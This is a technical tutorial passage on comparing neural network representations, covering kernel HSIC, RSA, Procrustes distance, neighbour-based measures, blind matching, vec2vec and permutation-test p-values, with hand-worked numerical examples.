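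### Zero HSIC and independence

Linear HSIC is a sum of squared covariances so, like linear CKA, it is zero whenever they all are. A nonlinear kernel can remove this blind spot. The usual choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical representations and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly it falls. Kornblith and colleagues set it to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so that multiplying all the activations by a constant doesn't change the score. RBF CKA is also invariant to rotations and translations, since they preserve distances.

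A kernel corresponds to a list of features, possibly infinitely long, that describes each input. HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between each feature of X and each feature of Y. For the linear kernel, the features are the units themselves. The RBF kernel is *characteristic*, meaning that any two different probability distributions differ in the average of at least one feature. If both kernels are characteristic, HSIC over the whole population of inputs is zero only if X and Y are independent.

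The guarantee doesn't extend to samples, where HSIC is almost always above zero. In the earlier example of y = x², with a bandwidth of 2 for x and 3 for y, RBF CKA is 0.22. The average over all re-pairings of the five inputs is higher, at 0.32, so 0.22 is no evidence of a relation. With fifty separate inputs, ten at each value of x, RBF CKA would still be 0.22, but the average over re-pairings would drop to about 0.03. A characteristic kernel makes any dependence detectable in principle, but the researcher still needs enough inputs and a suitable bandwidth.

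Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and they used the linear kernel by default. A characteristic kernel, such as the RBF, is still the better choice for detecting every kind of dependence.

A permutation test gives the same p-value whether the statistic is HSIC or CKA. Shuffling the rows of Y leaves HSIC(K, K) and HSIC(L, L) unchanged, so the denominator of CKA is the same for every pairing. The normalisation matters when comparing scores across networks, where raw CKA is also a problem because it is inflated in wide layers.

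### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is the neuroscientists' method of comparing tables of distances, as with the five photographs. Each table is an n × n dissimilarity matrix, symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, so RSA needs only the n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal. The score is the correlation between the two lists of entries, often by rank:

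RSA(X, Y) = corr(ranks of distances in X, ranks of distances in Y).

The four inputs have six pairs. Ranks are in brackets, from the smallest distance to the largest, and the last column shows what happens if we triple image unit 2:

| Pair | X | Y | X with unit 2 tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle – poodle | 1.4 (1) | 3.0 (2) | 3.2 (1) |
| Beagle – sailing boat | 5.1 (4) | 5.0 (6) | 5.8 (3) |
| Beagle – ferry | 6.3 (6) | 4.5 (5) | 8.5 (4) |
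| Poodle – sailing boat | 4.0 (3) | 4.0 (3) | 4.0 (2) |
| Poodle – ferry | 5.8 (5) | 4.1 (4) | 10.3 (6) |
| Sailing boat – ferry | 3.2 (2) | 1.0 (1) | 9.1 (5) |

For m pairs without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6D / [m(m² − 1)], where D is the sum of the squared differences between the pairs' ranks in X and Y. The first two columns give D = 8 and a correlation of 1 − 48/210, or 0.77. After the stretch, D is 32 and the correlation falls to 0.09. The two boats are the closest pair in the text network but are now the second most distant pair in the image network.

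The invariances of RSA depend on the dissimilarity measure. With Euclidean distances, as here, rotations, translations and isotropic scaling don't change the score. If the distances are compared by rank correlation, any change that preserves their order, such as squaring them all, also has no effect. But RSA often uses 1 minus the correlation between two rows of activations, as in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024). This correlation subtracts each row's mean over the units, which depends on the axes, so a general rotation can change the score, although reordering the units can't.

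RSA can miss nonlinear relations too. For the five values of x and y = x², the rank correlation between the two sets of distances is −0.05. The inputs −2 and 2 are the furthest apart in x but identical in y.

RSA and CKA are closely related. Centring a table of squared Euclidean distances as HSIC does gives −2 times the centred table of linear similarities. The cosine between two such tables (the sum of their products, divided by the product of their norms) is therefore exactly linear CKA. Ordinary RSA differs because it subtracts only the overall mean or replaces the distances with ranks.

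Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, use the same link to define a distance between networks:

CKD² = HSIC(X, X) + HSIC(Y, Y) − 2 HSIC(X, Y).

The square of CKD has an unbiased estimator, which CKA lacks, so estimates from limited data are right on average. But a CKD of zero means the two networks have the same centred similarities. For linear kernels, independence would make the last term zero and CKD large. Testing whether CKD is zero therefore tests whether the centred similarities are the same, which is close to the opposite of the independence null.

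### Procrustes distance and shape metrics

The orthogonal Procrustes distance measures how far apart two representations remain after the best possible rotation or reflection. Both matrices are first centred and scaled to a Frobenius norm of 1. The squared distance is then

d² = min over Q of ‖Y − XQ‖², with QᵀQ = I,

which has an exact solution. If UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY, the best Q is UVᵀ, and

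d² = 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖∗,

where ‖·‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. If one layer is wider than the other, adding columns of zeros to the narrower matrix makes the rotation possible without changing any distance between inputs.

For the toy pair, the nuclear norm of XᵀY before scaling is √584, or 24.2. Dividing it by the norms of X and Y, √32 and √22, gives 0.91, so the distance is 0.42 on a scale from 0 to √2.

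Procrustes has the same invariances as linear CKA. Both also miss any relation that leaves all the covariances at zero, because the nuclear norm is zero exactly when they are. However, Procrustes sums the singular values of XᵀY, whereas the numerator of CKA sums their squares. A few strong relations therefore dominate CKA, while many weak ones count for more in Procrustes.

*Shape metrics*, which Alex Williams and co-authors proposed for neural networks in 2021, build on this distance. The angular version is the angle whose cosine is the scaled nuclear norm, about 24 degrees here. Both the angle and the Procrustes distance satisfy the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The simpler "1 minus similarity" can violate it. For example, if the similarity is 0.71 between A and B, 0.71 between B and C, and zero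 between A and C, the distance from A to C is 1, but the other two distances add up to only 0.58. The inequality matters for clustering or mapping many networks, but not for a permutation test on one pair.

### Rotating and stretching the toy pair

Suppose we rotate X by about 53 degrees, so that the new unit 1 is 0.6 times the old unit 1 minus 0.8 times the old unit 2, and the new unit 2 is 0.8 times the old unit 1 plus 0.6 times the old unit 2. The entries of YᵀX change from 20, 4, 6 and −2 to 8.8, 18.4, 5.2 and 3.6, but their squares still add up to 456. The norm of XᵀX stays at 28, so CKA doesn't change. If we instead triple unit 2 of the original X, the squares add up to 616 and the norm of XᵀX rises to 65.1. CKA drops to 616 / (65.1 × 18), or 0.53.

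| Measure | Original | X rotated | Unit 2 of X tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| PWCCA | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Linear CKA | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| RSA, Euclidean distances and ranks | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Procrustes distance (0 = identical) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

Whether a score should fall after the stretch depends on what it is meant to measure. The network still contains the same information, and a linear classifier could still separate dogs from boats perfectly. But distances in the stretched network now mostly reflect unit 2, which has little to do with the text network.

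### Which measures track what networks do

In 2021 researchers had several similarity measures that often disagreed, and their reasons for preferring one were mostly intuitive. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed that a good measure should be *sensitive* to changes that affect what a network can do and *specific*, meaning that it doesn't respond to changes that don't affect this.

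They began with two informal checks on BERT, an early language model. The first, for specificity, compared models trained from different random starting weights. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own model. CKA did better, placing layer 7 closer to its counterpart in the other model than to layers 4 and 10 of its own. With Procrustes, the counterpart was closer only than layers four or five steps away.

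To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and recorded when each measure's distance between the reduced layer and the original exceeded its distance between two differently initialised models. They also tracked how accurately a linear classifier, or *probe*, could tell positive from negative film reviews using the remaining components. Its accuracy started at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

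| Measure | Components deleted before the change registers | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA performed poorly because it weights components by their variance. Suppose a representation has one component with variance 10 and a hundred components with variance 0.1 each. Deleting the hundred small components removes half the total variance, but linear CKA between the original and the remainder is still 0.995. The Procrustes distance is 0.77, more than half its maximum.

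Ding and colleagues then replaced these checks with benchmarks. For a set of representations, they took the one with the highest accuracy as a reference and computed its distance from each of the others. They then calculated the rank correlation between those distances and the differences in accuracy. A high correlation means that representations further from the reference also differ more in performance. The language results were:

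| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and random seed | Question answering (probe) | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Layer and random seed | Film reviews (probe) | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and seed | Film reviews (probe) | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS, sentences unlike the training data | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonym stress test | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
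| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical stress test | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

CKA and PWCCA each came first on some tasks and fell well behind on others. Procrustes was never far from the best, and Ding and colleagues recommended it for that consistency. On the language tasks it averaged 0.580, slightly ahead of CKA at 0.557 and PWCCA at 0.544. On the image tasks CKA and Procrustes were nearly tied, at 0.307 and 0.303, and PWCCA was impossible to compute because the layers had more units than there were images. No measure did well on the two stress tests.

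The HANS result also undermines the first informal check. Models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed ranged from 0% to nearly 60% accuracy on those sentences, so the seed substantially affected their behavior. PWCCA, which had looked too sensitive to seeds, tracked these differences in accuracy best.

These benchmarks cover a few small models and mostly compare networks of the same design. They don't measure how often a score leads to a false positive or its power to reject the independence null. A measure that is insensitive to small components may still be a good test statistic if the relation between two networks lies in the large ones.

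Later work extended the approach to more measures, including neighbour-based ones. The broadest extension is the ReSi benchmark of Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024). Bo and colleagues compared 19 vision models by their individual decisions as well as their accuracy, and found that Procrustes distance and linear CKA agreed best with these behavioural comparisons. Both measures also separated trained from untrained models well. Linear predictivity, a regression-based score popular in neuroscience, agreed only moderately with behaviour.

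## Measures that compare neighbours, and tests by prediction

CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance use every pair of inputs, including pairs with little in common. Huh and colleagues considered this too strict and compared only each input's nearest neighbours. They reasoned that the exact similarity between, say, an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. They chose this measure after seeing that CKA showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality.

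### Counting shared neighbours

For each input i, let N_X(i) be the set of its k nearest neighbours in X, not counting i itself, and let N_Y(i) be the corresponding set in Y. Mutual kNN is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

mutual kNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

Suppose we add a sixth photograph, of a bowl of lemons, to the beagle, the poodle, the sailing boat, the ferry and the oranges. Its representation is (3, 0, 5) in the image network, and its caption's is (3, 2) in the text network. With k = 2, the neighbours are as follows, closest first:

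| Input | Neighbours in X (images) | Neighbours in Y (text) | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | poodle, lemons | poodle, lemons | 2 |
| Poodle | beagle, lemons | beagle, lemons | 2 |
| Sailing boat | ferry, poodle | ferry, lemons | 1 |
| Ferry | sailing boat, oranges | sailing boat, lemons | 1 |
| Oranges | lemons, ferry | lemons, poodle | 1 |
| Lemons | oranges, poodle | oranges, poodle | 2 |

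The networks agree on 9 of 12 neighbours, so mutual kNN is 0.75, compared with an average of 0.40 for random pairings. Huh and colleagues used k = 10 with 1,024 image–caption pairs. In their summary of measures, they describe mutual kNN as "intersection over union", but their formula divides by k, not by the number of distinct inputs in the two sets combined. Intersection over union gives 0.67 for the six inputs, so anyone comparing published scores needs to know which version was used.

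Cycle-kNN uses a looser condition. Start at the beagle, move to one of its neighbours in the text network, and look up that input's neighbours in the image network. The cycle closes if the beagle is among them. One way to write the share of inputs with a closed cycle is

cycle-kNN = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ i ∈ N_X(j) for at least one j in N_Y(i) ],

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. All six inputs have a closed cycle, so the score is 1 even though the neighbour lists differ. Exchanging X and Y can change the score.

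CKNNA (centered kernel nearest-neighbour alignment) is a compromise between mutual kNN and CKA. It takes the centred similarities from CKA, K̄ᵢⱼ and L̄ᵢⱼ, but counts only pairs of close neighbours:

A(K, L) = Σᵢⱼ α(i, j) K̄ᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ,

CKNNA(K, L) = A(K, L) / √[A(K, K) × A(L, L)].

Here α(i, j) is 1 if j is among the k nearest neighbours of i in both networks, and 0 otherwise. If k is large enough that every other input counts as a neighbour, CKNNA becomes CKA without the terms that compare an input with itself. If we replace all the similarities in A(K, L) with 1, it becomes mutual kNN multiplied by n × k.

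### Order without size

Mutual kNN and cycle-kNN depend only on the order of the distances from each input, so squaring every distance in X would leave both scores unchanged. CKNNA uses the order to select pairs, then uses the size of their similarities to compute the score.

Stretching can change the order of an input's neighbours, so neighbour measures are not invariant to it. If we triple image unit 2, linear CKA for the six inputs falls from 0.73 to 0.62, but mutual kNN rises from 0.75 to 0.83. The stretch moves the boats away from everything else, so the poodle replaces the ferry as the second neighbour of the oranges, as in the text network.

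A large change in the representations can also leave mutual kNN unchanged. Suppose the inputs form tight clusters of dogs, cats and boats, each with more than k members. Every input's k nearest neighbours are then in its own cluster, so moving the cats from beside the dogs to beside the boats doesn't change them. Mutual kNN therefore has little power to detect a relation that exists only in the arrangement of the clusters.

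Small changes in distance can change the score if several distances are nearly equal. In the image network, the ferry is 4.5 from the oranges and 4.9 from the lemons. Shortening the distance to the lemons by 10% would make them the ferry's second neighbour and raise the score to 0.83. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to such swaps but also less local, and at k = n − 1 every list contains every other input, so the score is always 1. The same k also selects closer neighbours in a larger set of inputs, so scores from data sets of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

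### Spanning trees

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that mutual kNN and CKA differ in two ways. Mutual kNN is local and ignores the size of distances, while CKA is global and depends on it. If the two measures disagree, either difference could be the reason.

To separate them, You and colleagues needed a measure that spans the whole data set but ignores the size of distances. They used the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. To build it, go through the pairs from the closest to the furthest, and link a pair whenever its two members are not yet connected, directly or through other inputs. The tree is complete after n − 1 links. The score is the share of links that the two trees have in common:

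spanning-tree overlap = |T_X ∩ T_Y| / (n − 1).

You and colleagues call this "H₀ skeleton overlap", after the branch of topology that studies how separate pieces merge.

For the six inputs, both trees link the two dogs, the two boats and the two bowls of fruit, and both link the poodle to the lemons. The fifth link connects the ferry to the oranges in the image network's tree but to the lemons in the text network's tree. The trees share four of their five links, an overlap of 0.80, compared with an average of 0.33 for random pairings.

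Six points on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, show why the tree is global. With k = 2, both neighbours of each point are in its own group of three, so no neighbour relation crosses the gap. The spanning tree must cross the gap, and it does so between 2 and 8.

But that is only one link out of five. If all the distances are different, the link from each input to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the tree, so at least half of the links join nearest neighbours. Two networks could have a high overlap while disagreeing on most of the links between clusters. The measure is global in that the tree connects every input, but much of the score still comes from local agreement. This may partly explain why spanning-tree overlap and mutual kNN rose and fell almost in step across the model pairs that You and colleagues tested.

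They also defined variants of both measures that require the distances to agree. First, they divide all the distances in each network by that network's 90th percentile, which removes differences in scale. Each neighbour or link that the networks have in common then counts not as 1 but as

w = exp( −|log D̃_X(i, j) − log D̃_Y(i, j)| / τ ),

where D̃ is the rescaled distance and τ sets the strictness. If τ is very large, every weight is close to 1 and the variant equals the original measure. If two distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 at τ = 0.01. For the six inputs, spanning-tree overlap falls from 0.80 to about 0.48 at τ = 1 and 0.01 at τ = 0.1.

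Lowering τ can only lower the score before calibration, so the drop is not evidence about the networks. You and colleagues looked instead at whether more capable models still scored higher as τ shrank. Their strictest setting was τ = 0.0001, where a difference of 0.1% already reduces the weight to almost zero. The score then depends on the few pairs whose distances are nearly identical, and it is hard to think of a version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis that requires so much precision.

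### Predicting held-out pairs

Another approach is to use one network's representations to predict the other's. A researcher splits the pairs into a training set and a held-out set, centres both matrices on their training means, and chooses the matrix W that minimises

‖Y_train − X_train W‖² + λ‖W‖².

The penalty λ keeps the weights small, and the researcher sets it using the training pairs alone. The score on the held-out pairs is

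R² = 1 − ‖Y_test − X_test W‖² / ‖Y_test‖².

It is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average caption. Retrieval accuracy is easier to interpret. For each held-out photograph, the researcher predicts the caption's representation and checks whether, of m candidate captions, the true one is closest to the prediction. The chance level is 1/m.

Holding out pairs solves the problem that made CCA useless for wide layers. A linear map may fit the training pairs perfectly, but a map fitted to noise typically has an R² of zero or below on held-out pairs.

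Near-copies are a problem here too, because a map can succeed by memorising them if they appear on both sides of the split. An input and its near-copies should therefore all be on the same side.

Prediction can also work better in one direction than the other. If the image network encodes colour and shape but the text network encodes only shape, a map from images to text may be perfect while the reverse map fails on colour. Prediction is therefore useful for testing whether one representation contains the information in another, but a high R² in one direction doesn't mean the two have the same geometry. The type of map matters too, because a sufficiently flexible one could compute the caption's representation from raw pixels. A linear map limits this, and repeating the test with pixels or an untrained network in place of X measures how well the map can predict without the trained image network.

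### Joining two networks

*Model stitching* tests whether one network can use another's representation. A researcher takes the first k layers of network f, adds a new layer h, and continues with network g from layer l + 1:

F = g⁽ᴹ⁾ ∘ … ∘ g⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ ∘ h ∘ f⁽ᵏ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽¹⁾.

The researcher trains only h, usually an affine map, and leaves both networks unchanged. If F performs its task nearly as well as g, the two representations are compatible up to the transformation h.

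Huh and colleagues recount several such experiments. In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi stitched a network trained to recognise objects to one trained to recognise places. The stitched network performed well, and they found that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Later researchers stitched an image network to a language model with a single linear layer, and the combined model could caption images and answer questions about them.

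Stitching measures what the second network can use, which may be only part of what the first one represents. Some of the accuracy may also come from the affine map h. Between two layers of 1,024 units, h has just over a million parameters, which are trained to improve performance on the task. Random guessing is therefore too low a baseline, and the accuracy of the same stitch with an untrained first half is a better one.

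### Matching images to words without any pairs

A permutation test shuffles the captions and counts how many pairings score as high as the true one. *Blind matching* starts without the true pairing and searches for the pairing with the highest score. It matches every caption correctly only if the true pairing scores higher than all the others. It would fail with the five original photographs and the nearest-neighbour count, because the two pairings that swap the captions of the dogs and the boats score higher than the true one.

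Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried this with 32 image models and 27 language models. They averaged each image model's representations of all the photographs in a class, such as "cat" or "ship", and each language model's representations of several phrases naming that class. They then looked for the assignment π of names to classes that minimises

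Σᵢⱼ [ D_X(i, j) − D_Y(π(i), π(j)) ]²,

where D_X and D_Y are the distances within each network. The minimum corresponds to the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, a general measure of how far two sets of points are from having the same shape.

Ten classes have 3,628,800 possible assignments, few enough to find the best one with certainty. A random assignment gets 10% right on average. The most successful image model, DINOv2, learns from images without captions or labels. It got 80% right on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and 100% on CINIC-10, which has the same classes but different photographs. A random assignment gets eight or more of ten right about once in 79,000 attempts, so luck is unlikely to explain these results, even for the best of 32 models.

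The choice of measure made a modest difference. For DINOv2 and one language model, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 59% with mutual kNN, 64% with CKA and 70% with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. On CINIC-10, the corresponding accuracies were 70%, 80% and 79%. The Gromov–Wasserstein accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points across samples of photographs.

For larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues used two data sets with 100 classes each. They used the known pairing to select the subsets of classes on which the two networks agreed best, rather than using all 100 classes or a random selection. They then matched the classes within each subset without using the pairing. Accuracy was high for small subsets and fell as the subsets grew. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten classes from 100, so even two unrelated networks would agree closely on some subsets. Building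 a fair reference distribution would require shuffling the classes and repeating the selection after each shuffle. Without one, these results show that well-matched subsets exist, but not that they are more common than expected by chance.

Finding the best assignment is also difficult. On one ten-class problem, the best assignment was right for every class, but three standard approximate methods were only 19%, 34% and 38% accurate, because they found good assignments but not the best one. A failed match may therefore mean only that the search failed.

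The method also needs some labels, since someone has to sort the photographs into classes before averaging them. When Schnaus and colleagues replaced the classes with clusters that an algorithm found in the image representations, DINOv2's accuracy on individual photographs was 51%, again against 10% by chance.

Some of the agreement may come from the photographs rather than from training. Schnaus and colleagues found that similarity to a language model declined steadily as they shuffled more of the pairs, whether they used trained image networks, untrained ones or raw pixels, though the similarity was lower without training. They suggest that photographs of related things often have similar colours; many animals, for example, appear against green landscapes. They also found that untrained networks roughly preserve distances between images. Blind matching therefore needs an untrained network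 as a baseline, just as a similarity score does.

### Translating between text models

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, attempted blind matching with far more items but only one modality. They used text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single list of numbers for use in search. Their system, vec2vec, learns to translate one model's lists into another's. For each pair of models, they gave it one model's lists for a million passages and the other model's lists for a million different passages, so it had no matched examples to learn from.

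Vec2vec passes each representation through a common intermediate space and out into the other model's space. Several conditions guide its training:

- A second network tries to tell translated representations from genuine ones, and vec2vec learns to make this impossible.
- Translating a representation to the other space and back should return the original.
- Similarities between inputs should survive the translation.

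When Jha and colleagues removed any one of the main components, the share of exact matches fell to zero.

They tested vec2vec on new passages by checking whether each translation was closer to the correct representation than to any other candidate. In the results below, the two models are always built on different language models.

| Test data | Candidates | Chance accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
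| Questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 8,192 | 0.012% | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 0.125% | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 0.012% | 1–60% |

When two models were built on the same language model, their representations already matched at 99% to 100% on the first data set without translation. These pairs are therefore weak evidence for a universal geometry, since the match may only reflect their common starting point.

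Training was unreliable. Between unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs with different random starting weights reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed, and Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs. Picking the best of 15 can't explain an accuracy of 82% when chance is 0.012%, but someone without any known pairs would need another way to recognise a successful run. Vec2vec also needed a lot of data. For one pair of models, accuracy fell from about 92% to 1% when one of the two supplied only 10,000 passages, although 50,000 passages gave 81%.

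Results were weaker for CLIP, a model trained on millions of image–caption pairs. Accuracy between CLIP's text representations and those of the other models ranged from 0% to 72%. Jha and colleagues also translated a text-only model's representations of captions into CLIP's space and used them to search 5,000 photographs. The right photograph was among the top 16 for 23% of captions, compared with 0.3% by chance and 75% when CLIP encoded the captions itself. Because CLIP had learned from those pairs, this doesn't show that separately trained image and text models can be matched.

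### Why a match is stronger evidence than a score

The chance accuracy of a blind match is one divided by the number of candidates, regardless of the width of the layers. Raw CKA has no such simple baseline and can be high even for unrelated representations.

A match also requires more than agreement on broad categories. If two networks agreed only on categories, the best assignment would be random within each category and would get one input per category right on average. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are six animals and four vehicles, so agreement on that division alone would give an accuracy of 20%, far below 80%. If 8,192 passages fell into 100 topics, agreement on topics alone would give an accuracy of 1.2%.

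However, a successful match doesn't show that the distances in the two spaces are the same, because vec2vec is a nonlinear network and can bend one space to fit another. It works only if the spaces share enough structure, and have few enough symmetries, that just one translation fits well. The swap of dogs and boats in the five photographs is an example of a symmetry that prevents matching.

The experiments also support different conclusions. The strongest cross-modal result covers ten everyday classes, which are easy to photograph and name, and it uses averages that remove all variation within each class. The results with thousands of items compare text models with other text models, trained and mostly tested on passages from one source. Neither set of results shows that someone could match thousands of individual photographs to their captions without being given any pairs.

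### Choosing a measure

Benchmarks can help with the choice if they include cases where the right answer is known. The ReSi benchmark of Klabunde and colleagues, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, covers 24 measures, 14 network designs and seven data sets of images, text and graphs. Three of the measures compare neighbours. Its six tests are:

| Test | How the models differ | What a good measure should do |
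|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Random seed | Give lower similarity to models with a larger gap in accuracy |
| Outputs | Random seed | Give lower similarity to models that make more different predictions |
| Random labels | Share of training labels that are random | Rate models with the same share as more similar |
| Shortcuts | How often an artificial feature gives away the label | Rate models with the same frequency as more similar |
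| Augmentation | How much the training data is altered | Rate models with the same amount as more similar |
| Layer order | One model, compared with itself | Give lower similarity to layers that are further apart |

In the first two tests, Klabunde and colleagues use the models' predictions as the ground truth for similarity. In the others, they use how they built the models or the order of the layers. They explain that no general ground truth exists, because models can differ in accuracy, robustness, the features they rely on and much else.

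One measure is unlikely to be best at everything. If two models are equally accurate but only one relies on a shortcut, a measure that rates them as similar does well on the accuracy test and badly on the shortcut test. Ding and colleagues' benchmarks had already shown this kind of split, with CKA ahead on some tasks and PWCCA on others. ReSi compares only classifiers, and only within one modality, so it is a better guide to comparing similar networks than to comparing an image network with a language model.

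It makes more sense to start from the question, and to settle on a measure before computing any scores:

| Question | Measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Are the representations related in any way? | HSIC with an RBF kernel | Needs enough inputs and a suitable bandwidth |
| Do the networks agree on which inputs are close? | Mutual kNN | Can miss how clusters are arranged |
| Do they connect the whole data set in the same way? | Spanning-tree overlap | At least half of the links join nearest neighbours |
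| Do they agree on overall geometry? | Linear CKA or Procrustes distance | CKA mostly reflects the directions with the most variance |
| Do they agree on the distances between neighbours? | Distance-aware mutual kNN | The result depends on τ |
| Does one representation contain the information in the other? | Held-out prediction | The answer can differ by direction |
| Can one network use the other's representation? | Model stitching | Needs an untrained first half as a baseline |
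| Is the common structure detailed enough to identify single inputs? | Blind matching | A failure may be a failure of the search |

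## Running the permutation test

The procedure for testing independence is the same for every similarity score:

1. Fix the measure, the two layers, the preprocessing (such as averaging over tokens), the number of shuffles K and the cut-off α.
2. Compute the score of the true pairing, s₀.
3. Put the rows of Y in a random order, keeping each row intact and leaving X as it is.
4. Compute the score again with the same settings.
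5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, with a new random order each time, until there are K shuffled scores.
6. Compute p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as s₀) / (K + 1).
7. Reject the independence null if p is at or below α.

With a distance such as Procrustes, where low values mean similarity, step 6 counts the shuffled scores that are at least as low as the observed score. Some measures, including RSA, can be negative. Kalinina and colleagues counted only high scores, because a strongly negative score would have had no useful interpretation in their experiment.

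After every shuffle, the researcher has to redo any calculation that uses the pairing, because it is part of the score. In a prediction test, this means fitting a new map from X to Y each time. A faster version, also valid, fits the map once on the true training pairs and then shuffles only the held-out captions. Calculations that use only X or only Y, such as centring, need doing only once.

### Four inputs worked by hand

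Suppose networks X and Y each have a single unit. Inputs A, B, C and D have activations 0, 1, 3 and 7 in X, and 0, 2, 5 and 9 in Y. The score is the correlation between the two networks' lists of distances between pairs of inputs, as in RSA but without converting the distances to ranks.

| Pair | Distance in X | Distance in Y | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A – B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A – C | 3 | 5 | 15 |
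| A – D | 7 | 9 | 63 |
| B – C | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| B – D | 6 | 7 | 42 |
| C – D | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Sum | 23 | 30 | 144 |

Re-pairing the inputs changes which distances are matched, but not the average or spread of either list. The correlation therefore depends only on S, the sum of the products of matched distances, and equals (S − 115) / 30.2. For the true pairing, the correlation is 29 / 30.2, or 0.96.

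If we swap the Y rows of A and B, the distances in Y, in the order of the table, become 2, 3, 7, 5, 9 and 4. The products sum to 2 + 9 + 49 + 10 + 54 + 16 = 140, and the correlation falls to 0.83.

Four inputs have only 24 pairings, so we can try them all instead of drawing shuffles at random. The sum is 144 for the true pairing, 140 for the one above, 132 for two pairings and 128 for three. The other 17 have sums between 96 and 124. Only the true pairing reaches 144, so p = 1/24, or about 0.042. This is significant at the 0.05 level, but no result with four inputs could be significant at the 0.01 level.

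### Why false positives stay at or below the chosen level

If the null hypothesis is true and the rows are exchangeable, the true pairing is one more random pairing, so each of the K + 1 scores, including s₀, is equally likely to have come from it.

Let R be the number of scores at least as high as s₀, counting s₀ itself, so that p = R / (K + 1). For any whole number j, at most j of the K + 1 scores can have a count of j or less. If more than j scores did, the lowest of them would have more than j scores at least as high as itself, which is a contradiction. The probability that R is at most j is therefore no more than j / (K + 1). Taking j to be α(K + 1), rounded down, gives

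P(p ≤ α) ≤ ⌊α(K + 1)⌋ / (K + 1) ≤ α.

This argument holds for any similarity measure, layer width or distribution of activations. Ties between scores can only make false positives rarer.

The claim that all K + 1 scores are on an equal footing needs some care, because every shuffled data set rearranges the same numbers. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, point out that earlier proofs wrongly treated the shuffles as fresh simulated data. Their proof first fixes the set of all possible rearrangements of the data. Given that set, the true pairing and the shuffled ones are independent random draws from it.

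This works only if the allowed shuffles form a mathematical *group*. Leaving the rows in place must count as an allowed shuffle, each allowed shuffle must be reversible by an allowed shuffle, and doing two allowed shuffles in a row must be equivalent to doing a single allowed one. The set of all possible shuffles meets these conditions, but some reasonable-looking subsets do not.

For example, someone might use only shuffles that separate every photograph from its caption, to keep true pairs out of the null scores. In the four-input example there are nine such shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/10. But if the pairing is random, 5 of the 24 pairings get that p-value, so a test with a cut-off of 0.10 has a false-positive rate of 21%. The pairing with a sum of 140 is one of the five. It matches C and D as the true pairing does, so the restricted shuffles never compare its sum with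 144. With thousands of inputs the error would probably be tiny, but the false-positive rate would no longer be guaranteed to stay at or below the cut-off.

### Leaving out the "+1"

Dividing the number of high shuffled scores, B, by the number of shuffles, K, gives a bad p-value, as *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows. B/K is an unbiased estimate of the share of all pairings that score at least as high as the true one, but it varies from one set of shuffles to another and sometimes falls below the cut-off when the true share is above it.

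If there are no ties and the null hypothesis is true, B is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to K. The false-positive rate without the "+1" is therefore

(⌊Kα⌋ + 1) / (K + 1).

However strict the cut-off, this is never less than 1/(K + 1), because B is zero that often by chance.

| Shuffles K | Cut-off 0.05, without "+1" | Cut-off 0.05, with "+1" | Cut-off 0.001, without "+1" | Cut-off 0.001, with "+1" |
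|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0% |
| 100 | 5.9% | 5.0% | 0.99% | 0% |
| 200 | 5.5% | 5.0% | 0.50% | 0% |
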